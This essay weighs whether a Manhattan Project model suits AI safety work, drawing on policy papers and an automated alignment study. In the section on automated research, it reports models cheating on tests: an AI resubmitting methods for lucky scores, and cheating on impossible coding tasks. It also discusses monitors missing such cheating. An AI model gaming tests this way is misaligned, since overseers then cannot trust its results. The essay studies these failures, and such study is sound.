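Many people who worry about advanced AI want something much bigger than Britain's alignment fund. Some of them call for a Manhattan Project, by which they may mean that a government should try to build the most capable AI before its rivals do, run a project to make AI safe, or fund and coordinate many separate safety teams. The wartime programmes are a good guide to only some of this work.

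### Three proposals under one name

The best-known case for building AI first comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a joint venture with the leading companies. He describes his main claim as a forecast and admits that he is not confident the government would run the project well, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

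Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is about who should command superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon any country has, and concludes that it "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO". He also doubts that a private company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, and a thief could ignore the company's safety rules. Finally, he argues that competing companies would find it hard to stop and fix a problem, whereas a government that was clearly ahead could "spend some of our lead" on safety.

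*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed compelling the leading companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. Officials would sort AI research into three tiers of risk, and companies could do the riskiest training runs only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Academics would be able to study the internal workings of large models.

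Hammond writes that the Manhattan Project "didn't seek to decelerate the construction of atomic weaponry, but to master it". He argues that the market will not pay for some of the most useful AI experiments, such as training a powerful model to behave badly on purpose in order to learn how it fails. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion, so a government could afford to study models years before companies would find it profitable to build them.

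No equally famous manifesto argues for a coordinating funder. *Field Building Projects*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, calls AI safety "beyond any single research lab", and the Center supports other people's work with computing power, workshops and fellowships. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues more directly for variety, although it concerns the design of a single government project and takes no position on whether one should exist. It proposes giving each research agenda its own team, because "it is not currently clear which, if any, will yield results".

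In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending this kind of steering to AI companies. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer.

### Could anyone check the result?

The first question is whether AI safety research has a definite goal. It aims for AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, but nobody knows how to check this for a system more capable than the people checking it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, all at AISI, 2026) explains why. A developer cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals inside the model,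 and experiments on weaker systems. Somebody then has to judge how well a good result on a substitute predicts what the powerful model would do, and people are often bad at such judgements.

Adding more evidence helps less than it seems to when all of it relies on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a new model is secretly pursuing aims of its own, and each has a one in two chance of missing the problem. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong and every study misses the problem, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten, a hundred times higher. The Manhattan Project's parallel routes to bomb material were also vulnerable to a shared error.

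Scientists usually correct errors by trying again. Groves could send faulty magnet coils back to the factory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get a second attempt, because a developer who relies on a mistaken safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Some alignment work can still be checked. Researchers can often see and count the ways current models misbehave, and Hammond grants that developers learn something from releasing models while they are still weak. A mission to reduce a specific failure in today's models could have a definite goal, but a mission to guarantee that much more capable systems behave well could not, at least for now.

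### Who would use it?

The Army paid for the bomb and used it. A government that pays for an alignment method does not train the leading models, so it has to persuade the companies that do. Persuading these few companies is far easier than persuading every household to replace its boiler, but a method that makes a model slower or more expensive would face the difficulty that Mowery and his colleagues described for clean energy. The price of an AI service does not include the harm it might do to people who never bought it, so a company has little reason to pay to prevent that harm.

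Research money cannot give companies a reason to adopt safety methods, but rules might. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious incidents. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the signatories think the companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. Such a body would encourage the use of safety methods roughly as a carbon price would encourage the use of clean energy.

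### Is there a list of obstacles?

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that a crash programme can speed up a discovery only after researchers have broken the problem into defined parts that many people can work on at once. They call this the problem's "surface area". They suggest that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to buy. As a real example of starting too soon, they mention that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to create something close to what people now call AGI.

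Levin and Maas took the companies' modest spending in 2020 as a sign that nobody had a roadmap to AGI. By that measure the position has changed, given what companies now spend on data centres. Nobody spends on that scale on alignment, but this is weaker evidence that alignment lacks a roadmap, because companies might underspend on safety even if they knew exactly what to do.

In 1942 Bush's section leaders agreed on what each of their rival methods had to produce. Alignment researchers can list promising lines of work, but not everyone agrees that success in any of them would be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, include cryptographers who want to do for AI safety what their field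 did for secure communication, starting with precise definitions of "safe". They point out that testing can find failures but cannot show that whole classes of failure are absent.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that AI safety research will ever be finished. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They distinguish "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which change as people work on them. They consider it a tame problem to get current models to follow instructions, but a wicked one to control AI systems that are rapidly designing their own successors, which they compare to steering a large institution that can drift from its purpose. If they are right, a government would need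 a permanent organisation for this work, since a crash programme is supposed to end.

### Who could direct it?

The United States government started and ran the bomb project, and Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the crucial difference from AI, which private companies have built. These companies own the best models and most of the computing power, and they employ many of the researchers. New companies are also attracting talent. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised a total of $23 billion over two years, about as much as Operation Warp Speed's budget in today's money. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has reportedly raised $8 billion, nearly ninety times AISI's annual budget.

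OSRD reached university physicists through contracts, but it did not have to compete with employers offering them many times the salary for the same work. A modern government would face that competition, but it has some legal power to make up for it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a literal reading of the Defense Production Act would let the president control the supply of AI chips and compel companies to accept contracts, although lawyers dispute how far this could go in practice. Without such measures, a government can direct little beyond its own grants.

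Experts disagree about urgency, the last feature in the fit test. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity", in an interview that Singh quotes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign their letter. According to Infostart, he thinks the recent incidents show engineering mistakes more than a threat to human existence. AI researchers have no common fear like the one most of the wartime physicists had of a German bomb.

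### Locks and tests

Two narrower tasks fit the wartime model much better than alignment does. One is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A government could check its progress by hiring a team with the skills of a foreign intelligence agency to try to steal a copy. A successful theft would show what to fix, though the weights could still be vulnerable if the team failed.

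Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to stop the best-resourced thieves without government help. Much of the necessary engineering already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues class patching known weaknesses as a tame problem and guarding against disloyal employees as a wicked one, and the case of Klaus Fuchs supports them. Fuchs could carry much of the bomb's design in his head, but nobody can memorise the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a large model, so a data centre can make theft harder by limiting how much information leaves the building. This is the best argument for keeping the most capable models at a few guarded sites, on the model of Los Alamos. The argument is weaker for training methods, which a researcher can remember.

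The other task is building evaluations, tests that show whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a power station's computers. The government is the user here, because its officials need the results to decide what to restrict or whom to warn. The science is still young, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government project to need a large research effort just to write good tests and thresholds. But the work arrives steadily, as Enigma messages did, because each new model needs testing. The results have to reach the right official before the model is released to the public.

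Bletchley Park is the better guide here, and it also shows what can go wrong. The Army and the Air Ministry wanted to separate codebreaking from interpretation. An evaluation agency that sent ministers scores without interpretation would repeat that mistake, because a score means little to someone who has not seen how earlier models behaved under the same test.

The table applies the fit test to these tasks and to a project to build AGI first. The scores are as debatable as those for the historical cases.

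| Task | Definite goal | Sponsor is user | Science in hand | Central direction | Little outside adoption | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI before a rival | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Aligning systems more capable than people | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reducing known failures in current models | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
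| Securing model weights | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluating dangerous abilities | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Building AGI fits the Manhattan Project model much better than aligning it does, which should worry anyone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. A safety project with Groves's powers would be much better suited to building a powerful system than to showing that the system was safe, and its managers would be under pressure to show results. Its purpose could also change over time, as the bomb project's did.

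### Twenty-eight researchers and a team of agents

Los Alamos and Bletchley both depended on a few people whom their governments could not easily have replaced. If AI systems can now do some of the work of alignment researchers, a government might need fewer researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that they can. Two of the three have positions at or funded by Anthropic, whose model they used.

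The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to disguised requests for harmful help. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way of retraining a small model, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

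Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. If a model answered honestly 60 per cent of the time and retraining raised this to 80 per cent, the method had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which multiplies them and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it a third. This stopped the agents from neglecting a hard test.

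For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held when another AI system spent several turns of conversation trying to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost $4 an hour to run, excluding chips, so five agents would have cost about $130 by then. At $150 an hour, a researcher could cost up to $1,200 for one idea.

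The study does not present this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Stronger researchers at the leading companies, with more time, might have done better. The study did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. The choice of problem also gave the agents a great advantage, because every failure already had good tests.

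In a second experiment, which is more interesting for a funder, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Outside the search, people still chose the failures, selected and validated the tests, and set the rules.

Hut 6 divided its work between cryptanalysts and bombes in much the same way. A poor choice of tests could waste the agents' effort, as a wrong crib wasted a bombe run. When the agents had only one test to aim at, their gains did not carry over to other tests. Hut 6 could confirm a correct Enigma setting at once because it produced readable German, but an alignment method that does well on every available test may still fail on a problem that nobody has thought to test for.

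Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to real development. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to do this on a larger scale. However, the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

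Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect automated research to be harder to check than human research. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can write more papers than anyone can read. Some models already cheat when a task is too hard. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that Anthropic had made impossible. In the August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. They warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

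The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the agents succeeded on problems with clear tests and the AISI paper raises concerns about problems without them. For measurable failures, researchers' hours no longer seem to be the main limit, and money would probably go further on computing power and better tests than on salaries. An organisation like Bletchley, with a few people choosing problems and many machines working through them, would suit this work. Good judgement is still scarce for work on failures that can't be measured.

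A funder could also spend part of a larger budget on agents without bidding up researchers' pay as much, which would weaken Goolsbee's warning about sudden increases in research money. The supply of researchers may also be less fixed than it was. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes how Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, co-founded an AI safety institute in September 2026. OSRD also drew people from neighbouring fields, but the war helped it recruit them.

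### Would it provoke a rival?

The most serious objection to a state project to build AGI is that other states would try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to China's survival whether the project succeeded or lost control of what it built. They expect China to respond with spying, then sabotage of training runs, cyberattacks on cooling and power supplies, and perhaps missiles. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has a simpler objection. He thinks racing to build AGI before anyone can control it is suicidal, and that winning the race would not help.

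Aschenbrenner would reply that the race is coming anyway and that only a government can win it by enough to leave time for safety. The wartime record gives little reason to expect a long lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety work at the end. A modern project would also be much harder to hide. Germany and Japan did not try to sabotage Oak Ridge because they did not know what it was, but satellites can now photograph any large data centre.

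The sabotage argument also has a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues write that private companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. If foreign governments were as ready to attack as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, the companies' data centres should be targets too. Perhaps those governments do not yet believe the companies will succeed, or would hesitate more than the researchers predict.

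Hammond's safety project would face the same difficulty, because a foreign government could not tell from outside whether the project was using the world's most powerful computers to study dangerous AI or to build it. A funder that gave grants to many teams and published their results would not raise this suspicion. This is an argument for an OSRD-like portfolio, at least until states can inspect one another's data centres.

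### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach a model which answers to prefer, began partly as alignment research and later helped turn language models into successful chatbots. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of races between technology developers, in which spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Similarly, developers who can fix known failures with 2,400 examples may feel able to release the next model earlier.

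Hammond accepts a more direct version of this risk. He wants the government to train models more powerful than any company would, and he admits that one of them might be superintelligent, but he would rather find that out in a sealed laboratory. This argument depends on the laboratory being able to contain the model. October's letter from scientists attributes a series of recent incidents to weaknesses in how developers test and isolate advanced systems, according to Infostart. Until developers can reliably contain the models they already have, the case for deliberately building more dangerous ones is weak.

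This objection applies much less to protecting weights and testing for dangerous abilities, since neither makes a model more capable. A funder with many projects can also favour the ones that help rivals least, which isn't possible with a single project built around one enormous training run.

### Secrecy, and one bet too many

A guarded site would keep out outside critics as well as thieves. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue from the early nuclear years that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and undermine the trust that international cooperation needs. Outside criticism may be the best check available in alignment research, because success is so hard to measure. The AI agents in the August study also seem to have gained from open exchange. When Chen and colleagues removed the noticeboard where the agents read one another's results, the share of the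 gap closed on sycophancy fell from about 23 to 17 per cent, although they ran each version only once.

Defenders of a closed project can argue that it could appoint its own critics. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a board with legal power to stop work. She also wants a channel through which technical staff could get a formal ruling on their objections, which would address what happened to Szilard's petition in 1945. But auditors inside one project would read the same reports and probably share its assumptions, so their approval would count for less than that of outsiders.

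The companies are not open either. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside them, so a government project might be easier for Congress to examine than a private one. Congress could not easily examine Groves's project, however. Haste can also weaken outside checks, even without secrecy. Tsimerman's institute plans to bypass academic peer review to publish faster, which is reasonable if time is short but risky if its proofs contain errors.

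A central project might also settle on one approach too soon. The agents in the August study did this by themselves. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95 per cent did. But Chen and colleagues found that the agents sometimes switched when another method began to score better. In another trial, the researchers accepted only proposals that a second AI system judged new. The resulting method did much better on power seeking in the behavioural audit and worse on sycophancy, which suggests that variety is worth pursuing even though it often gives worse results.

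The Navy's money protected liquid thermal diffusion, and alignment research would benefit from similar protection, with more than one funder as well as more than one team. Teams that rely on the same AI model for their ideas may be much less varied than a list of grants suggests.

The reply is that somebody eventually has to choose between research directions. A theorist needs little more than a salary, but a training experiment on a leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars, and no funder could pay for sixty of those. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that separate teams should meet regularly and merge if one direction looks especially good. Oppenheimer ended the competition between bomb designs in a similar way in early 1945, although he could check his choice with a test in the desert.

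### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. She notes that they have become common, citing Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She accepts that the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a released model does its damage later, through whoever chooses to misuse it.

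Her comparison also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about command. He would move control of superintelligence from an unaccountable chief executive to the government, where one person already has sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans are uncomfortable with that arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that Congress would empower to block decisions, which would address this concern better than the transfer of control alone.

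Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. She found that researchers often use nuclear history without assuming that AI is similar to it. The history gives them a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also useful. This is a good defence of careful comparison, but it does not justify calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. Politicians who make such calls usually want the original project's budget and speed, and seldom an inquiry into whether the two problems are alike.

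### Evidence that would change the verdict

On present evidence, alignment research should look more like OSRD's search for malaria drugs than like Oak Ridge, mainly because nobody can yet check success or list the remaining obstacles. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the next generation of models' new failures using only what researchers know about the current one. If such forecasts came true for several generations in a row, tests on today's models would be measuring properties that persist in later ones, and a government could set a goal and check whether it had been met. A crash programme would also make more sense if specialists at rival organisations, asked separately, drew up similar lists of obstacles, with rough costs.

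The case for hiring more people would weaken if agents did well on research that has no ready-made score. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this by giving agents the notes and code from finished projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended, then seeing whether they reach the right conclusions. Success would justify moving a good deal of money from salaries to computing power. But if the gains in the August study disappeared after further training, or agents began to cheat in ways the monitors missed, even the measurable part of alignment would need more people to check it.

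A confirmed theft of a leading model's weights would strengthen the argument for guarded sites under government control. An agreement between the United States and China to inspect each other's largest data centres would also strengthen it, because inspections would make a single project much less likely to provoke an attack.
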